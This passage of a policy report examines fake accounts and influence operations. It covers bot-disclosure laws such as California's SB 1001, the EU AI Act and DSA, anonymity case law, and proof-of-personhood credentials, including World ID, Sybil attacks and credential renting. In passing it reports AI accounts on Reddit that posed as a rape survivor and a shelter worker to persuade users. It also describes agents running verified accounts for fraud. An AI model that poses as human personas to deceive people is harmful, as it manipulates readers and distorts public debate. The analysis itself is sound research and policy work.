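X lets users show a wider region instead of a country, which Bier presented as protection for people in places where speech carries penalties. The option helps only users who know about it and choose it before anyone records their country label. A country label reveals much less than the data Twitter's employees sold, because a phone number usually belongs to one person, while Iran has about 90 million people. But police can combine the label with other clues, such as an account's dialect and the events it describes. Proving that a label led to an arrest would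 be as difficult as in al-Sadhan's case, because the authorities rarely explain how they identified someone.

### Comparing private data, badges and locations

| | What readers could learn | How an operator could get around it | Whom it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private account data | Nothing, since only staff could see it | Separate phone numbers and email addresses for each persona | Anonymous critics of the Saudi government |
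| Paid check mark | That the account had a subscription, though many thought it proved identity | Pay about $8 a month | Nobody publicly, but buyers gave X their payment details |
| Country label | Roughly where the account connected from | Use a VPN | Foreigners posing as locals, Iranians with privileged access and people hiding their location |

The country label gave readers the most useful information, partly because many accounts posing as locals hadn't hidden their location, even though Bier had announced the feature about a month before it launched. It may become less useful, because operators can get around it with a VPN and an app from the right country's store, both of which are cheap. Sellers of false locations soon appeared after China introduced similar labels. Careless operators and ordinary users will still have accurate labels, but readers may trust a well-prepared fake more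 because it is labeled "United States".

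## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Since July 1, 2019, it has been illegal in California to use an undisclosed bot to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. The law, SB 1001, was the first of its kind in the United States, according to *Siri* (2018), a note to clients from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An earlier draft would have covered far more bots and required platforms to look for them. Legislators dropped these provisions after civil liberties groups warned that these provisions would expose anonymous users. The European Union's rules are broader, but like California's, they are easier to enforce against honest companies than against covert operators.

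### What SB 1001 covers

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), as enacted, defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. This excludes sockpuppets such as those run by Internet Research Agency employees, who wrote their own posts. It may also exclude many accounts that mix software and human work. ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' publication, gives the example of a customer-service account where an employee takes over after a few automated questions. An influence operator who writes a few of an account's posts each day could likewise argue that the account is not a bot.

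A defendant could also argue that an AI agent's posts result from a person, because somebody told the agent to post.

Using a bot breaks the law only if the operator:

1. intends to mislead someone in California about the account's artificial identity;
2. does so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message; and
3. wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

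An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* points out that the wording leaves unclear whether the law has one intent requirement or two. Suppose an undisclosed bot accurately lists a senator's votes on hospital funding to turn people against her. If prosecutors must prove intent to deceive people about both the bot's identity and the content of its posts, this bot may be legal, because everything it posts is true.

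The fox8 accounts, which promoted cryptocurrency scams, are close to the kind of bot the legislators meant to cover. The law probably doesn't cover the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, because they argued about people's opinions without trying to sell anything or win votes.

### Who can enforce it

SB 1001 sets no penalty and does not specify who enforces it. Prosecutors would have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an analysis of the original bill, the state's attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue under that law, but private individuals can sue only if they have suffered an injury and lost money or property.

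This makes the part about sales easier to enforce than the part about votes. A shopper who bought a worthless product because of a bot has lost money, which is usually not true of a voter who believed one. A volunteer's campaign bot also may not count as a business practice. Enforcing either part requires finding the operator and proving intent.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), which analyses a bill to strengthen the law, cites no case brought under the existing law in its first six years. There may have been some, but the analysis would probably have mentioned a successful case against an influence operation.

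### What legislators removed from the bill

The first version, from March 2018, applied to any bot used to mislead Californians about whether it was human, whatever the purpose. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users would have had to let people report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one, and send the attorney general regular reports.

Senator Robert Hertzberg, the bill's author, argued that bots misrepresent public opinion and that social media companies don't identify them. The committee wrote in its analysis that as many as 15 percent of Twitter accounts, or 48 million, were fake. That figure was the top of Varol and colleagues' range, which depended heavily on the examples they used to train their software.

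The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill in a letter to Hertzberg that May. EFF (2018) argued that platforms would guess which accounts were bots from signs such as internet addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm, and would mislabel people who use privacy tools or who dictate their posts because of a disability. It also argued that trolls could report their opponents as bots. The Knight essay adds that a platform would have little reason to investigate properly, since removing the account would satisfy the law.

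EFF argues that bot-labeling laws could threaten anonymity when a person's account is mistakenly labeled as a bot. To have the label removed, the person has to show that a human runs the account, which the posts can't prove. The platform will also want to check that the same human isn't running a hundred other accounts, so it is likely to ask for proof of identity. An anonymous critic of a local employer would then have to choose between giving the platform a legal name and letting readers dismiss the account as software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the same point in an article reproduced by Stanford CIS.

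This argument is strong against the original bill, because detection errors were certain and the 72-hour limit left little time for anything but a document check. It is weaker against disclosure requirements in general, because a platform could ask for some other sign that a user is human, although EFF noted in 2018 that bots were already getting better at passing such tests.

Hertzberg accepted most of the objections. The final law covers only sales and votes, and it imposes no duty on the companies that provide online platforms. EFF called the changes "a crucial victory". EFF and the Knight essay also praised the law for applying only to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but this seems to be a misreading. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the ban doesn't use, so the ban also covers bots on small sites.

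Removing the platforms' duties protected anonymous users, but it also meant that nobody has to look for undisclosed bots.

### Anonymous political speech in US law

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects the right to publish political opinions anonymously. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that banned unsigned handbills. The handbills in the case called for a boycott of merchants who allegedly discriminated in hiring. Justice Hugo Black wrote that persecuted groups had sometimes been able to criticise oppression "either anonymously or not at all".

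In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to elections. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some with her name and others as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax reported her, and the state fined her $100 because Ohio required campaign literature to carry a name and address. McIntyre had acted almost alone, so her plural signature was a minor form of astroturfing that slightly exaggerated her support.

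The Court ruled against Ohio by seven votes to two. It applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a law restricting political speech to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio argued that names help voters judge a leaflet, but the Court replied that the name of a private citizen they don't know helps them very little. Ohio also wanted to catch fraud and libel, but it already had laws against both, and its identification rule covered truthful leaflets too. The Court left open whether a narrower identification rule could be valid, and it distinguished Ohio's rule from rules that make campaigns report their spending.

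A US law requiring real names on political posts would have to pass this test, and it would probably fail for much the same reasons that South Korea's did in 2012. A bot label reveals much less, only that software is posting. EFF still considers a required label compelled speech that can change a message, for example when an artist wants the audience to wonder whether a person is behind an account. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) cites an appeals court's statement that disclosure rules face less scrutiny and that courts "routinely" uphold them. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question for bots.

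### Whether a bot's speech has protection

EFF reasons that a bot usually carries the speech of the person who programmed it. The Assembly committee accepts this for bots with scripted answers but thinks it is debatable for generative AI, because nobody chooses the words it produces. The committee cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology can weaken the connection between what software does and a person's right to speak. It also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who writes that AI has no more free-speech rights of its own than a toaster, but that restricting it might still violate people's rights.

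Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom the committee also cites, argue that a model's output may carry people's ideas if they carefully shape it to express their own views. Oddly, this would give someone running an influence operation a better claim to protection if they wrote detailed instructions for every persona than if they left a swarm of agents to work alone, though both approaches would deceive readers equally. A court would have to find out who the operator was to tell the two cases apart.

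### What the 2025 age-verification ruling allows

On June 27, 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify their users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. "Adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification," Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the six-justice majority, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash* (2025).

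The reasoning behind that sentence is narrower than its wording, which seems to allow identity checks anywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep them from it. The Court's majority treated the burden on adults as a side effect of that permissible aim. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that a law serve an important interest without being substantially broader than necessary.

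Political opinions are fully protected speech for everyone, so the Court's reasoning in *Paxton* doesn't support requiring people to show identification before posting them. In 2011 the Court refused to extend its special rule for minors even to violent video games. EFF thinks the Court decided *Paxton* wrongly but agrees that the Court's reasoning in the case covers only certain sexual material.

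Even so, states have had some success in defending age checks for social media as a whole. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce such a law while a lawsuit continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reports that an appeals court revived Ohio's parental-consent law in June 2026, partly because the industry group NetChoice wasn't the right party to defend children's rights. NetChoice plans to take the case to the Supreme Court. In October another appeals court let Georgia enforce its age checks, as Law360 reported in *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. But a federal judge blocked similar rules in Nebraska in June,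 according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

These laws aim to protect children rather than regulate bots, but they could affect anonymity more than any bot law. To find users under 16, a platform has to check adults too. An age check doesn't have to record a name, but many people will prove their age with a document that shows one. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Paxton* dissent that a website might sell such information, lose it to hackers or have to surrender it under a subpoena.

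### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies whether or not a bot is selling something or seeking votes. Three of its duties matter for fake accounts:

- Companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
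- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They must also disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that summer postponed other parts of the Act but left Article 50 mostly unchanged. They gave companies with generators already on the market until December 2, 2026, to start marking the output. A company that violates these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

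An operator who connects an open model to a set of fake accounts would probably count as the provider of a system that interacts with people, so hiding the AI would break the law. European authorities could act against a business such as LKM Company, the French agency whose AI-written articles carried invented reporters' names, but they can do little about an operator in Tehran. The editorial exception also lets a propaganda site with a real owner publish AI-written articles without a label if an employee checks each one.

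The Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission fined X, puts duties on the platforms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate, and their assessments must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation. The act is closer to California's original bill than to the law the state passed, but it has no 72-hour limit and each platform can choose its own measures. Users can appeal when a platform removes their posts or suspends them. EFF's concern still applies, because a person wrongly suspended as a bot has to convince the platform that they are real.

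### Newer bills and proposals for official ID

In 2025, California legislators tried to extend SB 1001 with AB 410, a bill covering any generative AI account that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, regardless of its purpose. Operators would have had to make each bot disclose what it was in its first message and answer truthfully if anyone asked. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 for each violation. Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a Senate committee shelved it on August 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

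AB 410 would still have missed many covert accounts. Its author limited it to bots that communicate autonomously, which exempted those with some human oversight. The Zurich researchers said that one of them checked every comment their accounts posted on Reddit, so those accounts might have been exempt.

Other recent laws cover chatbots that aren't disguised as human users on social platforms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes a California law on "companion chatbots", which requires disclosure and, unlike SB 1001, lets injured users sue.

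Proposals to tie accounts to real identities predate current AI models. AB 1950, a California bill from 2018, would have made social media sites label automated accounts and link each one to a natural person. In 2026 the state's legislators focused on age instead and considered AB 1709, which, as amended, let users under 16 keep an account only if the platform removed "addictive features". EFF opposed it as a threat to the privacy of all Californians, not only children.

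In January 2025 Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, made the most direct proposal, calling for platforms to link every account to the EU's digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. People could still post under nicknames, but the authorities could identify them if they committed a crime. South Korea's real-name law worked in much the same way and didn't stop the intelligence service's commenters.

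### Honest and covert operators

A company with a registered address, lawyers and a reputation loses little by labeling its customer-service bot. The operator of a covert persona has a strong incentive to ignore the law, because disclosure would make the persona useless. The operator may also live in a country that won't cooperate with an investigation, or work for the government, as some do in Iran and China. Lamo and Calo conclude in *Regulating Bot Speech* that disclosure laws fit poorly with the goals that states give for them.

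The Assembly committee acknowledges that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots, but argues that widespread labels would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. The Knight essay predicts that SB 1001 will influence businesses and political campaigns, which have something to lose, and provide a remedy when they hide their bots. The cases support this second argument better. Rally Forge, which recruited teenagers to post for Turning Point, was an American firm with American clients, and a disclosure law that also covered hired commenters could have applied to it. SB 1001 doesn't apply because people wrote the comments.

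Labels may not make readers more careful, because labelling the bots that disclose themselves could also make the remaining accounts look more trustworthy. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 accounts are bots and 60 of them disclose it. Bots then make up 40 of the 940 unlabelled accounts, or about 4 percent, down from 10 percent before labelling. Readers would be right to trust unlabelled accounts a little more, and the 40 undisclosed bots would benefit from that trust.

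## Proof of personhood without proof of identity

Labelling laws depend on operators admitting that they run bots. Another approach is to let honest users prove they are people, if possible without giving their names. A *personhood credential* is a digital token that proves its holder is one real person without revealing which person. Cryptographers have known how to build similar tokens since the 1980s, but it is much harder to prevent one person from collecting many of them.

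### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call one actor's use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*, after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for networks of computers that share work. Such a network might store a file on five machines in case an attacker controls one of them. If a single attacker secretly controls all five, the extra copies give no protection. Sockpuppets exploit readers in a similar way, by making one person's opinion look like agreement among several strangers.

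Douceur asked whether a network could detect duplicates without a trusted authority. The network could give every newcomer a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But the weakest legitimate machine has to be able to solve it, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much power can pass as 1,000 newcomers. If the network gives out the puzzles at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of newcomers. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under the unrealistic assumptions that participants have equal resources and coordinate perfectly. Platforms have the same problem with phone checks and paid badges, since anyone with more money can get more accounts verified.

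An authority that gave each person exactly one identity would solve this, but Douceur didn't explain how it would check for duplicates. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Governments already do much of this work when they issue identity documents, which is one reason proposals against fake accounts so often turn into real-name rules.

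### How a personhood credential works

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose credentials that let people prove to a site that they are human without revealing who they are. The researchers include OpenAI and Microsoft staff, academics, and Renée DiResta, who has studied many of the platforms' takedowns. They require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link that person's activity on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records. The proposal assumes that AI can't appear in person or break strong cryptography, so it is only as secure as the algorithms it uses.

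One version would work like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and hasn't enrolled before. It can record that someone has used a particular passport number without recording which credential that person received.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number and calculates a matching public number from it. The issuer adds the public number to its list of valid credentials. The secret stays on the phone.
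3. When the person joins a site, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true. Here the claim is that the phone holds a secret matching some number on the issuer's list. The site doesn't learn which number.
4. The phone also sends a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, calculated from the secret and the site's name. The site stores the tag and refuses a second account with the same one.

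Suppose Maya's secret is 9. A simple way to make tags is to give each site its own number, raise that number to the power of the secret, and keep the remainder after dividing by 23 (written "mod 23").

| What Maya does | Site's number | Calculation | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a political forum | 5 | 5⁹ mod 23 | 11 | Accepted |
| Joins a news site | 7 | 7⁹ mod 23 | 15 | Accepted |
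| Tries to open a second account on the forum | 5 | 5⁹ mod 23 | 11 | Refused, because the forum already has an 11 |

If the two sites compare records, they find an 11 and a 15, with nothing to show that both belong to Maya. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the tag comes from the same secret as a listed credential, or she could invent a new tag each time. With numbers this small, anyone could find her secret by trying all the possibilities, so real systems use numbers far too large to search this way.

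If Maya breaks the forum's rules, the forum can block tag 11, and she can't come back with the same credential. A site could also allow three accounts per credential, so that one person could keep, say, a professional account and a private one.

Adler and colleagues warn that sites can still recognise people who use the credential by their browser settings or a reused email address. If Maya loses her phone, an issuer that keeps no link between people and credentials doesn't know which one to cancel, and if it simply issues a replacement, she may have two. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem, but if each renewal came with a new secret, her tags would change too, and a banned user could start again.

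Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one could exclude people or dictate terms to everyone else. Having several loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts credentials from three issuers, a determined person can open three accounts. That is a nuisance, but three accounts are far less useful to an influence operation than a thousand would be.

### World ID

The best-known attempt to provide proof of personhood worldwide is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It launched in 2023 as Worldcoin and offered people cryptocurrency for signing up. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person is real and hasn't enrolled before. Adler and colleagues acknowledge advice from a Tools for Humanity employee but say that their paper doesn't endorse World ID.

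The project had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. By April 2026 the Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people, less than 2 percent of the company's goal of one billion, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that relayed a *Business Insider* report. The company began laying off staff that June. People have to visit an Orb in person, and many don't want to hand over biometric data.

Checking for duplicates also gets harder as a biometric system grows, because the system must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose the chance that two different people's irises wrongly match is one in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would turn away about 1.8 percent of honest newcomers as duplicates, and with a billion enrolled, about 63 percent. A worldwide system therefore needs an error rate far lower than one in a billion.

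Regulators have objected mainly to how the project collected its data. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, lists several orders:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent.
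- In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order for a similar reason.

Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also taken action against the project. Some governments later lifted their restrictions, as Adler and colleagues noted in 2024.

World has had more success with companies than with the public. In April 2026 it announced new or expanded deals with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and VanEck, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports. Since October, Zoom's business customers have been able to use World ID to detect deepfakes. The software compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the video from the call, then shows a "Human" badge for 24 hours by default. This helps a bank check that the finance director on a call is real, but it has little to do with anonymous speech, since people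 on a work call usually know each other's names.

Reddit is a closer test, because most of its users write under pseudonyms and the Zurich researchers ran their AI accounts there. Semafor's *Reddit considers iris-scanning Orb developed by a Sam Altman startup* reported in June 2025 that Reddit was considering World ID. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* that the company wants to know whether a user is a person but nothing else about them. He calls passkeys "the most lightweight way" to do this. A passkey is a login key stored on a device and typically unlocked with the user's face or fingerprint.

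A passkey can show that somebody touched a phone, which would inconvenience an operator running thousands of automated accounts. But one person can make a separate passkey for each account, so passkeys don't show that two accounts belong to different people and wouldn't stop a patient sockpuppet operator.

### Government credentials and the EU wallet

A government could issue personhood credentials to everyone who has a tax number. It wouldn't have to issue them itself, because many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data. An app can read the chip and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the passport is genuine without revealing the holder's name. Adler and colleagues cite working prototypes of this and a similar credential that the Canadian province of British Columbia already issues.

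The largest government project is the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet app. The European Commission says every member state will have to provide at least one wallet, and using it will be optional. The deadline is December 24, 2026, but a Latvian official said practically no country would meet it. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission was still working on certification requirements in December.

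EU law requires very large platforms to accept the wallet and to let people use it with pseudonyms. In a March 2026 open letter published by AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, campaigners warned that the draft technical rules would let platforms comply by using their existing passkeys, without ever properly connecting to the wallet. They argued that this loophole could make the right to a pseudonym worthless.

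The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, was more positive about one part of the draft. Its *Formal comments on the draft Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2026) welcomed an article that would require sites to accept pseudonymous logins through the wallet. Sites would also have to link each new pseudonym to a signed statement about the user, for example that the user is over 18.

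Member states voted on the rules on June 18, 2026. According to *The Law Cannot Fix What Technology Has Broken*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, campaigners won mandatory registration certificates, which help the wallet stop companies asking for more data than they need. But they lost on pseudonyms and on protection against tracking. States must also put a portrait in the wallet, although they can let citizens opt out. The group advises people not to use the wallet until independent experts have audited it.

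A good pseudonym hides the user's name, but a personhood credential must also give the site a tag, or something similar, to stop the same user from registering ten pseudonyms. A wallet that relies on passkeys alone won't provide such a tag or an equivalent.

### Vouching by other users

In the third approach, existing members vouch for people they know, starting from a small group whom the organisers have checked in some other way. It requires no passport or iris scan, so it could suit refugees and others without documents. However, it is much easier for friends to confirm that someone exists than that the person has no other account.

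Suppose a forum accepts anyone for whom three members vouch. A man with three groups of friends who don't know each other can join once through each group under a different name. His three accounts can then vouch for a fourth, and for any number after that. Douceur proved that, in general, once colluding accounts reach the required number of vouchers, they can create as many identities as they like.

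If the forum let each member vouch only twice, the man would have to stop after three more accounts. But honest membership would eventually stop growing too, because each newcomer uses up three vouches and adds only two. Adler and colleagues suggest adding biometrics or other signals, but this removes much of the reason for choosing vouching. These systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video of the applicant, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

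| | How it checks for duplicates | Who may be left out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | Compares iris scans | People far from an Orb or unwilling to use one | Sensitive data and dependence on one company's hardware |
| Government credential | Uses existing identity records | People without documents | The state can refuse credentials or create false ones |
| Vouching | Relies on acquaintances | People who know no members | Colluding members can vouch for invented people |

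### Renting credentials

An operator who can't forge credentials can pay people for theirs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites don't limit how often someone can use a credential. People there would verify many accounts and hand them over to AI. If sites allow only one account per credential, the operator has to find a new person for each account.

If the operator pays $15 a person, a thousand accounts on one platform cost $15,000. The same people can open accounts on three other platforms, which lowers the price to $3.75 an account. If the first platform bans half of the accounts each month, the operator needs 500 new people a month to replace them. Including the first thousand, that comes to 6,500 people and $97,500 over a year, about as much as the Internet Research Agency spent on its Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

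The real price is unknown, but a government could afford several times this, though a cryptocurrency scammer might not be able to. Recruiting 6,500 people could be harder than paying them, because software can't do it alone and any of them might talk to a journalist. Middlemen would probably do some of the recruiting. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

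They argue that limits also make credentials more expensive, because people who sell their only one can no longer use it. This is less convincing for people who don't want to post on X, since they would lose nothing by letting a stranger post there with their credential. The decisions in Kenya and the Philippines suggest that modest payments can persuade people to have their eyes scanned, so similar payments might persuade them to rent out the resulting credential. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a "grotesque market" in which AI systems try to acquire authenticity from the most vulnerable people.

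Sites could ask for a fresh selfie every week, so that an operator renting a credential had to keep going back to its owner. This would probably raise the rent, but it would also annoy honest users and require more biometric checks, and the owner could still sell the selfies.

### Real people who use AI agents

Some people will verify an account themselves and then let an AI agent run it, which no check at sign-up can prevent. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could give a verified dating profile to an AI and use it for fraud, but they argue that one profile does much less damage than hundreds. On r/ChangeMyView, the Zurich researchers would have needed up to 34 credentials for their 34 accounts. With only one account, their AI could have written equally persuasive replies, but it could not have claimed to be a male rape survivor in one thread and a shelter worker in another without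 risking that somebody noticed.

AI agents have many honest uses, and a credential can show that a real person is responsible for an agent. If the agent causes harm, the site can suspend that person's right to verify others. A "human" badge may therefore mean only that a person is responsible for the account, not that a person wrote the post. Readers could easily misunderstand the badge, as many did with Twitter's blue check mark. In October 2026 World launched banking tools that include agent verification (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*), but Torpey reports that World named no bank as a customer.

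### Exclusion and hostile issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Adler and colleagues cite both figures as reasons to offer several kinds of credential and to keep them optional. But even an optional check can shrink the audience of people who don't have a credential. If a platform shows verified accounts first, or readers assume that unverified ones are bots, a refugee's posts can reach almost nobody without one.

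A hostile government could deliberately refuse credentials to its critics or issue false ones to its own operators. South Korea's intelligence service had to hire civilians who could pass the identity check in their own names, but a service that controlled the issuer could add a few thousand invented people to the list. The privacy protections would make this hard to detect, because outsiders see only numbers and can't check whether a particular number belongs to a citizen. If a country with 10 million adults had issued 9 million credentials, an extra 5,000 would not stand out.

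Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. Sites could also stop accepting credentials from a country's issuer if they distrust it, but they would then reject the credentials of that country's dissidents as well as those of its government's operators.

Unlinkable credentials protect people better than China's internet ID, which lets the police connect a person's accounts. If Saudi Arabia's informants at Twitter had looked up a critic who registered with one, they could not have identified the critic from the tag. But any phone number or internet address that Twitter also kept would still have revealed the critic's identity.

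### Pressure to give up anonymity

Privacy groups fear that a check designed to reveal nothing about users will make it easier to demand personal information from them. Once most people carry official documents in an app, a site can request a name as easily as proof of personhood, and users in a hurry will press "accept". In *The eID Wallet still doesn’t deserve your full trust* (2026), EDRi asks the Commission to ensure that nobody has to give a legal identity where the law doesn't require it. Politicians are already discussing whether people should use the wallet to prove their age on social media, and Spain's prime minister has proposed linking every account to it.

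Adler and colleagues argue that platforms may start demanding identity documents anyway if they can't tell people from AI, and that a credential proving only personhood would give them a less intrusive option. They also acknowledge that if verified people keep abusing others, users may feel they have to reveal more about themselves to seem trustworthy.

Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome depends largely on what sites are allowed to ask for. A personhood credential protects anonymity if the law makes sites accept it in place of an identity document. If sites can demand both, the credential just adds another check. The EU's registration certificates matter for this reason, although they restrict only what companies request through the wallet.

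### Fewer accounts, but not more honest ones

A personhood credential would have made some of the 2026 operations harder. The platform aimed at Malaysia managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, and LKM Company had more than 250 commenting on its articles. Each operation would have needed hundreds of willing people or rented credentials. Such credentials are most useful against false consensus, in which one operator poses as many people. They do much less against a single persuasive persona or a forged recording.

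A personhood credential would not have stopped operators who already employed enough people. Officials in Zhanggong, the teenagers working for Turning Point and the staff of a front organisation could all have obtained credentials honestly. The credential shows that a person exists, but it does not show who pays them, whether they believe what they post, or where they live. A verified user in Saint Petersburg could still pose as a Texan. A site could also ask for proof of residence, but every extra fact makes it easier to identify an anonymous user.

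Adler and colleagues report no field trial in which personhood credentials reduced manipulation. They argue from what it would cost to get round the limit. World's sign-ups and business deals show that some people and companies will use such a system, but they don't show that any platform has fewer fake accounts because of it. The nearest comparison, South Korea's real-name law, required more information than a personhood credential would, yet the intelligence service's paid commenters got past it.

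A platform could test personhood credentials by requiring them in some randomly chosen forums and not in others. Researchers would then compare how many coordinated accounts they found in each group and how many real members stopped posting, since the requirement could drive away whistleblowers as well as sockpuppets. They would need a way of counting fake accounts that works equally well in both groups. Adler and colleagues note that no standard method exists and recommend developing one.
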